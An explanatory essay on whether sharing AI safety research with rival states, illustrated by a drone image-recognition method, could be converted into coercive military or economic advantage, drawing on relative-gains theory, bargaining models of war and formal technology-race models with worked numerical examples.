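# Can AI safety research be turned into military or economic power?

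## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing unintended harm. Much of it is engineering, such as making a system cope with conditions its designers did not foresee or letting people stop it when it goes wrong. A government that has these methods has a reason to share them, even with rival states, because an AI failure in one country can injure people in another. It also has a reason to withhold them, because they could make AI more reliable and therefore more useful to a rival's armed forces and industries. Analysts of international security disagree about how much weight to give this risk.

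Smoke, camouflage netting or stickers placed to fool it can make ordinary image-recognition software mistake one object for another. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that prevents these errors, and its government must decide whether a rival state may have it. The rival flies armed drones that pick out targets by camera, some of them near civilian air routes. A drone that mistook an airliner in haze for a military transport could kill several hundred people, many of them from countries outside the dispute. The method would make that mistake less likely, but it would also let the drone find a tank hidden under netting. The laboratory cannot share the protection for airliners without also improving the drones' targeting.

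Knowledge of this sort already passes between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that since 2017 American researchers have collaborated more with colleagues in China than in any other country, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author. They also note that deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced machine learning in 2015, came from a team at Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that the American company set up to draw on Chinese talent.

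Governments have moved more slowly. According to the American account, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of very advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that make rivals more transparent to each other, and judges that they would not change the balance of AI power. Handing over the drone method differs from these steps because it would give the rival a new capability.

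### Reliability, robustness and controllability

"Safety" covers several properties of a machine, and they need separate names because a state can improve one without improving the others.

Reliability is how consistently a system does its task under the conditions its makers built it for. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the American standards agency, adopts an international definition: the ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A claim of reliability therefore covers only those conditions. For example, a targeting program is reliable if it consistently identifies armoured vehicles correctly in the clear desert daylight in which engineers tested it, and a hospital program is reliable if it flags the same kind of fracture every time in X-rays from a familiar model of scanner.

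Robustness is how well a system keeps working under unfamiliar conditions or deliberate attack. A drone is robust if it still recognises an airliner through smoke, as is a self-driving car that can read a stop sign in the first snow of winter or after a vandal has put tape across it. NIST places deliberate attack mainly under security and resilience, while a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) covers doctored inputs, known as adversarial examples, under robustness. The wider sense, which includes attacks, suits military questions better because an enemy deliberately creates many of the unfamiliar conditions on a battlefield.

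NIST's account of robustness also requires a system in an unexpected setting to keep potential harm to people low, even if it cannot perform as usual. A drone could meet this requirement by seeing through the haze and identifying the airliner, or by detecting that the image was too poor to judge and holding its fire. Either would save the passengers, but only the ability to see through haze would also let the drone hit targets it otherwise could not.

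Controllability is how well people can direct, correct and stop a system. Under ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from the two main international standards bodies, a controllable system must be able to show its state to whoever is in charge, in a form that makes control possible, and to accept and carry out that person's instructions. A system that can no longer receive or carry out workable instructions is in what the specification calls an "out of control state", which a broken communication link can cause. A military drone is controllable if its operator can see a bus drive into the target area and call off the strike, but it may stop being controllable if an enemy jams the radio link. A bank's trading program is controllable if staff can see what it is buying and halt it within seconds.

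A drone may have some of these properties and lack others. It may be reliable in the desert but useless in fog, or robust enough to keep finding targets through smoke and jamming after its operator has tried to recall it.

Armed forces ask for the same properties, and not only to protect bystanders. The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. The "reliable" principle requires the same testing for a system's safety, security and effectiveness, within defined uses and over its whole life. The "governable" principle requires the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Commanders will learn from a test programme that meets the reliability principle whether a weapon is safe and whether it works, often from the same trials.

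### From a gain to a threat

The relative gain is the amount by which one state benefits more than another from an arrangement that can benefit both. If the laboratory's own country already has drones that see fairly well through smoke, and the rival's drones can barely see through it, the shared method may spare both countries some accidents but improve the rival's drones much more.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish the risk that joint safety research helps a rival catch up from the risk that it advances AI in general. A state might regret the research because it advanced dangerous capabilities everywhere, even if no country drew ahead. A state that leads, or believes it leads, also worries that the exchange will narrow its lead. The rival might apply the results directly, or it might benefit from knowledge and equipment it could access through the project.

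A state can gain more than another without being able to threaten it. Coercive advantage is the ability to extract concessions by force or by a credible threat of harm. A state that could sink its neighbour's merchant ships has it, and so may a state that could cut off a product its neighbour cannot buy elsewhere. Either state can benefit without carrying out the threat. Convertibility is how far a state can turn a gain of one kind, here better safety methods, into coercive advantage. If the rival used the new image-recognition method only to read X-rays, its people's health would improve, perhaps more than in the country that invented the method, but it is hard to see what its diplomats could demand as a result. Using the method in strike drones would create a threat much more directly. Economic uses fall between these two cases. Dependable AI might raise output in factories and hospitals,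 the extra wealth might pay for weapons or make other countries dependent on the rival's exports, and the rival might then exploit that dependence, but any of these steps could fail.

According to one argument in international relations, a state should worry about a rival's relative gain only if the rival can turn it into military or economic power. So knowing that safety research benefits a rival, or benefits it more than the state sharing it, is not enough to decide whether to share.

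### The trade-off as Imbrie and Kania put it

Imbrie and Kania (2019), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a policy brief for CSET, described a choice the United States faces in dealing with China and Russia. Cooperation on AI safety and security can lower the risk of accidents and strategic miscalculation among great powers. But it may also make machine-learning techniques more reliable, and so enable competitors to deploy military AI "more quickly and effectively". Speed and effectiveness are separate advantages for a rival, which could deploy a better weapon without deploying it any sooner.

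Imbrie and Kania still favoured careful engagement. In a later article for CSET, they argued that sharing accident-prevention techniques, even with a potential adversary, may sometimes benefit both sides. Their precedent was the American offer during the Cold War to share permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable without an authorising code. For AI, they suggested that American, Chinese and Russian experts might explore failsafe mechanisms and supervisory algorithms, but they conceded that such an exchange could be one-sided or exploited. They were concerned with shared accidents, failures that harm the rival or third parties as well as the state that caused them. Russia was reportedly planning to field Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone able to navigate by itself, by 2027. If one lost its way and entered another country's waters, that country's safety would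 depend on the quality of Russian software.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made a similar appeal in an October 2026 opinion article, *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*. It warned that the United States and the wider world might suffer greater harm if Washington withheld security knowledge for competitive reasons. The article advocates for a government that would like fewer American restrictions, and it does not address what a Chinese weapons designer might do with the knowledge.

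The 2019 brief left open how sensitive different countries are to safety, reliability and assurance when they field weapons. Imbrie and Kania wrote that this question was beyond the scope of their paper but deserved further study. Their description of military behaviour allows for high or low sensitivity. They feared that powers seeking an advantage would rush out unsafe or untested systems, but they also observed that bureaucracy and the difficulty of testing may slow armed forces down. The trade-off depends on the answer, because a military that rushes would use safety research given to it very differently from one that waits.

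### The usability effect and the accident effect

Two claims about the drone method are in play, and both can be true.

The usability effect occurs when safety research leads a state to field AI it would otherwise have held back, or makes the AI it fields more effective. Engineers can show that an aircraft's control system has an extremely low chance of failure, but another CSET primer, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explains that modern machine learning comes with no comparable guarantee. Many systems cannot be deployed without the risk that an unforeseen situation will make them fail. A cautious commander may hold back such a system, and research that reduces the risk gives the commander less reason to do so. Bucknall and colleagues describe this route when they note that a rival might repurpose safety advances to raise a system's "suitability for deployment". They distinguish it from a capability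 externality, which is an improvement in general AI capability that comes as a side effect of safety research. Their example of a capability externality is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and tends to improve both its performance and its safety. The usability effect does not require a gain in capability. For example, a drone that recognises no more objects than before becomes more usable once its owners know when they can trust it.

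The accident effect occurs when safety research prevents failures in AI that a state would have deployed anyway. The method protects airliners, for example, if the rival's drones would fly near the air routes whatever the laboratory decides.

Their relative size depends on how likely the rival was to field the drones anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of the rival's drones would cause ten harmful failures a year without the method and two with it, and that the rival is certain to field the fleet once it has the method. If the chance that it would field the fleet without help was 90 per cent, sharing cuts expected failures from nine a year to two and raises the chance that the fleet exists by only ten percentage points. If that chance was 10 per cent, sharing raises expected failures from one a year to two, although each drone fails a fifth as often, because the fleet is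 now certain to exist. In general, sharing lowers expected failures only if *q* × *b* is less than *p* × *a*, where *p* and *q* are the chances of fielding the fleet without and with the method, and *a* and *b* are the yearly failures of a fielded fleet without and with it. In this example, that requires a chance above 20 per cent that the rival would have fielded the fleet without help.

The calculation is incomplete. It assumes that the rival takes no more risks with the safer drones than with the old ones, which rules out what economists call risk compensation. It counts only failures, so it misses the other half of the usability effect, which is that even a rival certain to field its drones gets ones that hit more of their targets. It treats fielding as a yes-or-no choice, when a shared method may simply bring deployment forward by a year or two. It also assumes that the safety improvement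 is real. CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* examines how far good laboratory results can justify confidence in a system's behaviour outside the laboratory, often before real-world trials are possible. If the test scores are misleading, a rival may field drones because of safety gains that never appear in use, and the method then has a usability effect with little or no accident effect to offset it.

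Whether a state would have deployed an AI system anyway depends on the use as well as the state. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that there is at least one task neither government is ready to give to AI. Yet in January 2026 the US Department of War (2026) ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment" in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. For a drone that such a department was about to field anyway, the accident effect would be large, and the usability effect would mostly be better aim. If the same government was holding back a system because it did not trust the software, a safety method could lead it to deploy that system.

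## When a rival's gain becomes a threat

Sharing the drone method could benefit both countries but benefit the rival more. International relations scholars have disagreed since the 1980s about whether a state should refuse a deal like this.

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and the fear of attack, start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them from one another. Liberal institutionalists accepted that anarchy makes cooperation harder, but held that international institutions could help states cooperate. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misunderstood how anarchy affects states' willingness to cooperate. On the realist view, a state may refuse a deal that would leave it better off because it fears that its partner will gain more and could later use the advantage against it.

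Powell (1994), a critic of Grieco, observed in *Anarchy in international relations theory* that Grieco held that any formula for what a state wants must include separate terms for its own gain and its gain relative to others. A simple version is *V* − *k* × (*W* − *V*), where *V* is what the state gains, *W* is what its partner gains, and *k* is how much the state minds a gap in the partner's favour. Suppose the drone method saves the sender accidents worth 3 and the rival accidents worth 5. If *k* is 0.5, the sender values the deal at 3 − 1 = 2 and accepts. If *k* is 2, it values the deal at 3 − 4 = −1 and refuses, even though the deal would leave it 3 better off.

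According to The Open University's *China and the USA*, many realists expect concern about relative gains, and therefore *k*, to be greatest toward a powerful and antagonistic rival and lower toward a state that poses little threat. But the formula cannot explain why *k* differs between relationships, and it gives a gap in hospital safety the same weight as a gap in military targeting.

### How force turns a relative gain into a loss

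Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the dispute between realists and institutionalists to the constraints that states face, above all the possibility that one of them will use force. Earlier scholars had mostly traced it to different assumptions about what states want. If a state could fight without losing too much, it can turn a larger gain today into an advantage that lets it take something from its partner tomorrow, so its relative gain becomes the partner's absolute loss. The two can cooperate despite unequal gains when fighting would be too damaging for either to use an advantage this way.

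The blog essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains the change with a comparison from economics. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it is a monopoly or has many competitors, and they explain its behaviour by its market. In Powell's approach, a state's concern about relative gains likewise depends on its security situation, so scholars have to explain that concern rather than assume it.

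Arms can also benefit a state without a war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Each can use its arms to deter an attack or take territory, but the arms also affect how the two settle other disputes. A relative advantage in arms may therefore bring a state an absolute gain in negotiations.

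A later model by Powell lets us work out when a threat of force is credible. Powell built it in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) to find out whether war is more likely between equal or unequal states. In the model, two states share a territory. The first holds a fraction *q* and the second holds the rest. The first proposes a new division, and the second can accept it, reject it and make a counter-offer, or attack. They take turns making offers until one accepts or attacks, and in the meantime each keeps what it has.

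An attack leads to a war that one side wins outright. The first state wins with probability *p*. If it wins, it takes the whole territory, which Powell values at 1, and if it loses, it gets nothing. Either way, fighting reduces its payoff by *c*. Its expected payoff from war is therefore *p* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) × (0 − *c*), which simplifies to *p* − *c*.

Peace and the results of war both last, so Powell adds up the payoffs over all future periods, using a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 to give later periods less weight. Fighting at once is worth (*p* − *c*)/(1 − δ) to the first state. Keeping its present share for ever is worth *U*(*q*)/(1 − δ), where *U*(*q*) is the value it places on that share. The denominators are the same, so the state does better by fighting only if *p* − *c* is greater than *U*(*q*). A state that is indifferent to risk values half the territory at one half.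 A risk-averse state values a guaranteed half more than an even chance of getting all of it, so it needs better odds before it will fight.

Powell found that the danger of war depends on the gap between what each state has and what it could expect to get by force. When the gap is small, each state would lose more by fighting than it would gain, so neither attacks. As the gap grows, at least one state becomes willing to fight, and war generally becomes more likely. In this model, war also requires uncertainty about the other side's willingness to use force, because states that know each other's payoffs always reach a settlement.

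In Powell's model, war is least likely when the distribution of power mirrors the distribution of benefits. Two older theories differ, one holding that equal power keeps the peace and the other that one side's dominance does. In the model, a leading state that helps a rival catch up does not necessarily make itself less safe. For example, if the rival holds half the territory but would have only a 30 per cent chance of winning a war, raising that chance to 34 per cent gives it no reason to fight.

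### A worked example

*Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how scholars have come to see war as a failure of bargaining, in which the parties miss an agreement that would have left all of them better off than fighting. The example below follows that approach, but its numbers are illustrative and are not Powell's.

Two states share a gas field under a disputed sea. The field is worth 100, and each takes 50. If they fought, each would have an even chance of winning all of it. Neither minds risk, and each knows what war would cost the other. One state then shares a safety method that makes its rival's drones more dependable, which raises the rival's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.54.

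If war would reduce the rival's payoff by 10, the rival can expect 54 − 10 = 44 from fighting. It already has 50, so carrying out a threat would leave it 6 worse off. The sender knows this, so it can refuse any demand even though the rival's armed forces are stronger than before.

If the rival's losses from fighting would be only 2, it can expect 54 − 2 = 52 from war. That is more than the 50 it has, so it can credibly demand another 2. The sender does better to concede this than to fight, because war would leave it with an expected 46, minus its own losses from fighting.

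In general, the rival can extract

max(0, Δ*p* × *S* − *c*),

where Δ*p* is the increase in its chance of winning, *S* is the value of the stake and *c* is its cost of war. The zero covers cases in which fighting would cost more than the added strength is worth.

This formula applies when each state's share matched its chance of winning before the exchange. A rival whose share was smaller than that needs less of a gain in strength before it can credibly threaten war. If it holds an amount *h*, began with a probability *p* of winning and could not profit from war before, the formula becomes max(0, (*p* + Δ*p*) × *S* − *c* − *h*). Suppose the rival holds only 42 of the gas field and war would cost it 10. Before the exchange it could expect 40 from fighting, so it could not credibly threaten war. Afterwards it can expect 44 and can demand 2 more.

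| Rival's present share | Rival's cost of war | Payoff from fighting before sharing | Payoff from fighting after sharing | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 44 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 48 | 52 | 2 |
| 42 | 10 | 40 | 44 | 2 |

These are the smallest concessions that would remove the rival's reason to fight, and a skilful negotiator might get more. In a lecture on the bargaining model (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2023), the bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. It runs from one side's chance of winning minus its own cost to that chance plus the other side's cost. If war would cost each state 2, both would prefer any settlement that gives the rival between 52 and 56, so the rival might gain as much as 6. According to the lecture, war results if the two sides cannot divide a stake that is worth more than the bargaining range.

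The sender has to weigh the concession against the accidents that sharing prevents. Let *L* be the harm those accidents would have done to the sender, measured in the same units as the gas. On these assumptions, sharing leaves the sender better off if *L* is greater than the concession. If war would do the rival 10 units of harm, any positive *L* is enough. If war would do it 2 units of harm, sharing leaves the sender 1 unit better off when *L* is 3 and 1 unit worse off when *L* is 1. Preventing a drone crash in the rival's own desert adds nothing to *L* unless the sender also cares about the rival's citizens. *L* can be negative if the method leads the rival to deploy drones it would otherwise have held back.

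Grieco's formula and Powell's approach can give opposite answers about the same exchange. Suppose sharing saves the sender 3 and the rival 30, mostly by preventing accidents in the rival's hospitals and factories. With *k* at 0.5, the deal is worth 3 − 13.5 = −10.5 to the sender under Grieco's formula, so the sender refuses. Under Powell's approach, the rival's 30 matters only if it changes the rival's chance of winning or its cost of fighting. If it changes neither, the sender should accept.

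### Cheap force and expensive force

In an all-out nuclear war, each state could lose far more than the gas field is worth. If the rival's losses were 1,000, even certain victory would leave it with 100 − 1,000 = −900, so no improvement in its drones could make such a war worth starting. Cyber operations and drone strikes endanger few of the attacker's own people and may bring it only small losses. A small military gain is therefore more likely to support a threat of these attacks than a threat of nuclear war.

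Even limited attacks can be risky for nuclear powers because they may escalate. Suppose the rival would lose 1 directly by launching a drone campaign against gas platforms and would run a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, in which it would lose 1,000, as before. Its expected loss is 1 + 10 = 11, which is more than the 4 that the better drones are worth. If the chance of escalation were 0.1 per cent, the expected loss would be 1 + 1 = 2, and the rival could demand 2. The result depends on a small probability that neither government can measure well.

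Safety research can reduce the losses a state expects from using force. If operators can reliably recall a drone, a limited strike is less likely to grow into a larger war. If the drones rarely mistake airliners for military transports, the attacker is less likely to turn third countries against it. Both improvements prevent accidents, but they also mean a state has less to lose by attacking deliberately. If sharing raises the rival's chance of winning by four points and also cuts its expected losses from war from 10 to 3, the rival can demand 1, although the better odds alone would have brought it nothing. A sender therefore needs to estimate what the losses from war would be after the exchange.

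A cheap use of force may also achieve little. A cyberattack might shut down a gas platform for a week, but it could not occupy the field. If the cheap method could win only 10 of the field's value of 100, a four-point improvement would be worth 0.4, which would not cover a cost of 1. The stake in the formula has to be what that kind of force can win.

Low cost does not necessarily give the attacker an advantage. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) extends Fearon's model and finds that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions, whereas many scholars think the world is more dangerous when attacking is easier than defending. Powell's 1996 model gives neither side an advantage, so it cannot settle whether offensive advantage increases danger. Trager's result is a reason not to treat a method as dangerous merely because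 it improves weapons suited to attack.

### What the example leaves out

Grieco called Powell's 1991 model constructive but criticized it, in a published exchange titled *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), for leaving out important reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing the value of different assumptions about states' preferences and constraints. A year later he added that Grieco's separate term for relative gains might be right for a particular model but was not necessary in every model. He suggested that Grieco's formula could be a "reduced form", a shorthand for the result of an interaction it does not describe. On this reading, *k* stands in for the odds and costs of a possible war.

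The disagreement matters most if leaders dislike falling behind even when nobody can use the gap against them. Powell's approach would then fail to predict some of their refusals, but it would still help a government decide whether refusing protects the country from coercion or only satisfies a wish to stay ahead.

#### More than two states

Most of the reasoning so far has involved only two states, which Powell called the most significant limitation of his 1996 model. Duncan Snidal, the third participant in the exchange with Grieco, had argued in 1991 that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Suppose two countries share research, and one gains 5 while the other gains 7. The first falls 2 behind its partner, but if there are eight other countries, it also moves 5 ahead of each of them.

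Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions allowed him to avoid the realist arguments. Snidal answered with an additional proof that his main result did not depend on those assumptions. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) reached a similar conclusion about economic cooperation after the Cold War. He argued that when there are several great powers and alliances can shift, a state is unlikely to make itself safer by cooperating less. He added that economic conflict can make a potential threat worse.

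These arguments are less reassuring to a state that fears one particular rival. Moving ahead of eight neutral countries does not help it resist the ninth. The United States and China watch each other closely, so the two-state case may describe their position better than Snidal's does. But other states still matter. If the rival could get the same safety method from a third country, the sender's refusal would not prevent the increase in the rival's chance of winning. Only the part of that increase that depends on the sender's help counts.

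#### Threats and the cost of preparing for them

In the example, the rival gets its 2 by threatening to fight, and no war takes place. The threat works because the rival would gain from carrying it out. The same condition applies to a threat to cut off exports, where the main loss from following through would be trade.

The example leaves out the cost of staying armed, and Fearon shows why this can matter. A state that arms to deter an attack gains less from peace because it must keep paying for the weapons. This makes attacking more attractive to it, which gives its opponent a reason to arm more heavily too. The two can agree to limit their arms, but only until further cuts would make attacking the better choice for one of them.

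Suppose the rival has to spend 7 on arms to keep its half of the gas field, and that a war would end the need for this spending whoever won. Peace is now worth 43 to it instead of 50. Before the exchange, it could expect 40 from a war costing 10, so it preferred peace. With the sender's method, it can expect 44 from war, which is 1 more than peace is worth, so it can demand 1. The simple formula gave zero for this case.

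The sender can also spend money to restore the balance. If spending 1 would bring the rival's chance of winning back to 0.50, the sender would prefer that to conceding 2. Its loss from sharing would then appear in its defence budget, with no visible threat or concession.

#### Gains that accumulate

A government that judges each exchange separately may miss their combined effect. Suppose war would inflict losses of 10 on the rival, and each exchange raises its chance of winning by four percentage points. After the first exchange it can expect 44 from fighting, and after the second 48, both less than the 50 it already has. After the third it can expect 52, so it can demand 2 more than it has. A fourth lets it demand another 4. The rival's expected losses from war protect the sender only until the rival's accumulated gains exceed them. After that, each further gain increases what the rival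 can demand by the full amount of the gain.

Concessions can also accumulate. In Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, two states bargain over territory repeatedly, and how they divide it in one period determines each side's chance of winning a war in the next. Gas revenue could have the same effect if the rival spent it on weapons. In the earlier case, where war costs the rival 2, each unit it gains might also raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point. The first 2 units would then raise that chance by a full point, which would let the rival demand 1 more unit, then another 0.5, and so on. The sender would eventually give up 4, twice what the simple formula predicts.

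A state that shares research with a rival can protect itself by adding up the effects of past exchanges before it agrees to another. It can also ask for research in return, since the rival's chance of winning may not change if both sides' drones improve equally. But a state cannot take back a method once the rival's engineers understand it, and a promise to use it only in hospitals would be hard to enforce.

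#### Not knowing what war would cost the rival

The example assumed that the sender knows the rival's cost of war. Suppose instead that the sender thinks costs of 2 and 10 are equally likely. Putting the average, 6, into the formula would be misleading, because the formula would give no concession, yet a rival with a cost of 2 would fight if the sender refused its demand.

Suppose the sender would lose 10 by fighting, so that war would leave it with an expected 46 − 10 = 36. If it refuses the demand, it has an even chance of ending up with 50 or 36, an average of 43. Conceding 2 leaves it with 48, so it should concede. A rival that would actually lose 10 by fighting can make the same demand and collect the same 2, although it would never have fought. This bluff could not have worked before the exchange, because neither kind of rival could have gained from war.

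The rival's cost of war may also change after the sender decides. If the sender shares a method when war would cost the rival 10, the rival will still be using it if cheaper drones later reduce that cost to 2. But if the rival's share initially matches its chance of winning, the smallest concession it will accept cannot exceed Δ*p* × *S*, even if war costs it nothing. In the example, that limit is 4. If sharing would spare the sender more than 4 in accident losses, the sender should share regardless of what war would cost the rival, provided that the rival cannot bargain for more than the minimum and that its gains do not accumulate.

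## Formal models of safety in a technology race

The bargaining examples treated the accidents that sharing prevents as a fixed amount, *L*, but that amount depends on how the rival flies its drones once it has the method. Its commanders could keep flying their old missions and have fewer accidents. They could also send the drones into thicker haze and closer to civilian air routes, because better software has made those missions less dangerous. This second response, called risk compensation, prevents some of the accident reduction the sender hoped for and gives the rival more military capability than flying the old missions more safely would.

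### Spending safety on performance

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) opens with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems act on human values and tell every company and government about it. Yet several years later, the systems in use are as risky as before. The app's model explains this by the safety-performance trade-off, the choice between a more capable version of a technology and a less dangerous one.

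The players are competitors building a risky new technology, and each chooses how much risk to accept. A competitor that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, which brings it a larger benefit if no disaster happens. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, compares this to an investor who accepts more risk for a higher return. A safety breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer. A competitor could keep its old performance and lower its risk, but extra performance now adds less risk than before, and a rival that pursues it may overtake a competitor that doesn't. When all the competitors reason this way, the risk they add can cancel the entire safety gain.

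Competitors cannot keep turning safety improvements into performance if further performance eventually becomes prohibitively expensive. Once a competitor reaches that limit, a safety improvement lowers risk instead. A small improvement may leave total risk unchanged, because competitors below the limit use it to increase performance. A large one takes them to the limit, and the rest of it makes the technology safer. Competitors who care little about safety are probably at the limit already, so safety research may do the most good when competitors are like this.

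The model treats the limit as fixed, but Modeling Cooperation concede that a safety improvement might encourage researchers to develop technologies that raise it. Competitors at the limit would then compensate too, though probably less than those far below it.

### A toy model with one actor

The toy model below is much simpler than Trager and colleagues' and has only one actor, but it shows why the limit matters. The actor chooses a level of performance, *x*. The chance of a disaster is *a* × *x*, so *a* is the danger that each unit of performance adds, and safety research lowers it. Without a disaster the actor gains *x*. With one it gains nothing and loses *D*. Its expected payoff is

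*x*(1 − *ax*) − *axD* = *x* − *ax*² − *aDx*.

A little more performance changes this payoff at the rate 1 − 2*ax* − *aD*. The actor does best where that rate is zero, which gives

*x* = (1 − *aD*)/(2*a*) = 1/(2*a*) − *D*/2.

Multiplying by *a* gives the chance of disaster at the actor's best choice:

*ax* = (1 − *aD*)/2.

When safety research lowers *a*, it also lowers *aD*, so the chance of disaster goes up.

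If *D* is 20 and *a* is 0.02, the actor chooses 25 − 10 = 15 units of performance and runs a 30 per cent risk. If research halves *a* to 0.01, the actor chooses 50 − 10 = 40 units and runs a 40 per cent risk. This is in its own interest, because its expected payoff rises from 4.5 to 16, whereas staying at 15 units would have raised it only to 9.75. A neighbour that would also lose 20 in a disaster is worse off, because its expected loss rises from 6 to 8.

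Now suppose that nobody can build a system with more than 25 units of performance. After the improvement the actor stops at 25, the risk is 25 per cent, and the neighbour's expected loss falls to 5.

| Danger per unit, *a* | Performance, no limit | Risk, no limit | Performance, limit of 25 | Risk, limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 15 | 30% | 15 | 30% |
| 0.018 | 17.8 | 32% | 17.8 | 32% |
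| 0.014 | 25.7 | 36% | 25 | 35% |
| 0.012 | 31.7 | 38% | 25 | 30% |
| 0.010 | 40 | 40% | 25 | 25% |
| 0.005 | 90 | 45% | 25 | 12.5% |

With the limit in place, a 10 per cent cut in *a* raises the risk to 32 per cent. The risk peaks at about 36 per cent, where the actor first reaches the limit. It returns to its original 30 per cent only after research has cut *a* by 40 per cent, and further cuts reduce it below that level.

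The toy model also includes the usability effect. The actor does not use the technology if *aD* is 1 or more. When *D* is 20 and *a* is 0.06, *aD* is 1.2, so the actor does not use it and there is no risk. If research halves *a* to 0.03, the actor deploys a system with 6.7 units of performance and accepts a 20 per cent risk.

An actor that ignores its own losses, so that *D* is 0, is already at the performance limit of 25 units when *a* is 0.02, and it runs a 50 per cent risk. Halving *a* cuts that risk to 25 per cent without raising performance. For a more careful actor, with *D* at 20, halving *a* cuts the risk from 30 to 25 per cent and raises performance from 15 to 25 units. Sharing safety research with the careless rival therefore reduces risk more than sharing it with the careful one, and it avoids a gain in performance that might raise the rival's chance of winning a war.

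### Which assumptions make the risk rise

Unlimited performance is one of them, as the table shows. The toy model also assumes that research cuts the risk of disaster by the same proportion at every level of performance, so the most ambitious systems benefit most. Research might instead remove one kind of failure that is equally likely in modest and ambitious systems. If *a* stays at 0.02 and the research takes ten percentage points off the risk at every level, the actor raises its performance from 15 to 17.5 and the risk falls from 30 to 25 per cent. The risk would have fallen to 20 per cent if performance had stayed at 15, so compensation uses up half of the improvement.

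The rise in risk also depends on *D* being a fixed amount greater than zero. If *D* is 0 and performance has no limit, the actor doubles its performance whenever research halves *a*, and the risk stays at 50 per cent. A fixed loss of 20 deters the actor less when success is worth 40 than when it is worth 15, so an improvement that lets it aim higher also makes it less cautious. Penalties could offset this effect. If a treaty doubled the actor's own loss to 40 when research halved *a*, the actor would choose 30 units of performance and the risk would stay at 30 per cent.

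An actor in a race may not be cautious even when *D* is large, because it may expect its rival to cause the disaster anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race, in which the fear that a rival will arrive first outweighs the value of waiting.

Modeling Cooperation say that an outright rise in risk is possible in Trager and colleagues' model but "highly unlikely" in practice. It requires both an improvement that works at all levels of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins the competition. The toy model meets the first condition, but the second does not apply because the model has no competition. Its 40 per cent shows that a rise is logically possible but is not a forecast for any real technology.

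### Hostility and the gap between competitors

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. They conclude that if competitors have been holding back the most dangerous technologies, risk compensation will cancel some of the benefit of safety improvements to them, or even raise the overall risk. The toy model's actor with *a* = 0.06 is an extreme example of this, because it took no risk until research made the technology usable.

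In the model, the behavior of a state that is behind also depends on how hostile it is. If it is only moderately hostile or not very capable, it holds a risky technology back until it catches up. A very hostile state that is closer to the leader cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage, but the shared risk falls if it catches up.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state has a fixed research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The winner deploys the technology, and its safety level is the probability that it does so without a disaster. Both states receive 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − *η*, where *η* measures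 the enmity between them. How much a state gains by cutting corners on safety depends on a factor called decisiveness.

A state that leads its rival in performance by *d* wins the race with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, it wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 62 per cent if *m* is 5 and 88 per cent if *m* is 20. A state therefore gains little by giving up safety when luck largely decides the race, but both states have a strong reason to cut corners when a small lead is enough to settle it.

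Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know only their own capability, or neither state's, risk increases with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. When each state knows both capabilities, they prove only that a race the better performer always wins is riskier than one decided by luck, though their simulations show risk rising steeply between these extremes. When each state knows both capabilities and the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1. With *η* at 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If its lead shrinks to 0.09, the chance is 90 per cent.

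In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a method that helps a rival catch up makes the race more dangerous, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model it can make a race between bitter enemies safer. The difference may come from timing. Emery-Xu and colleagues let each state choose once, with its capability fixed, while in Stafford and colleagues' dynamic model a state that is behind can wait. A government should know which kind of race it is in before relying on either result.

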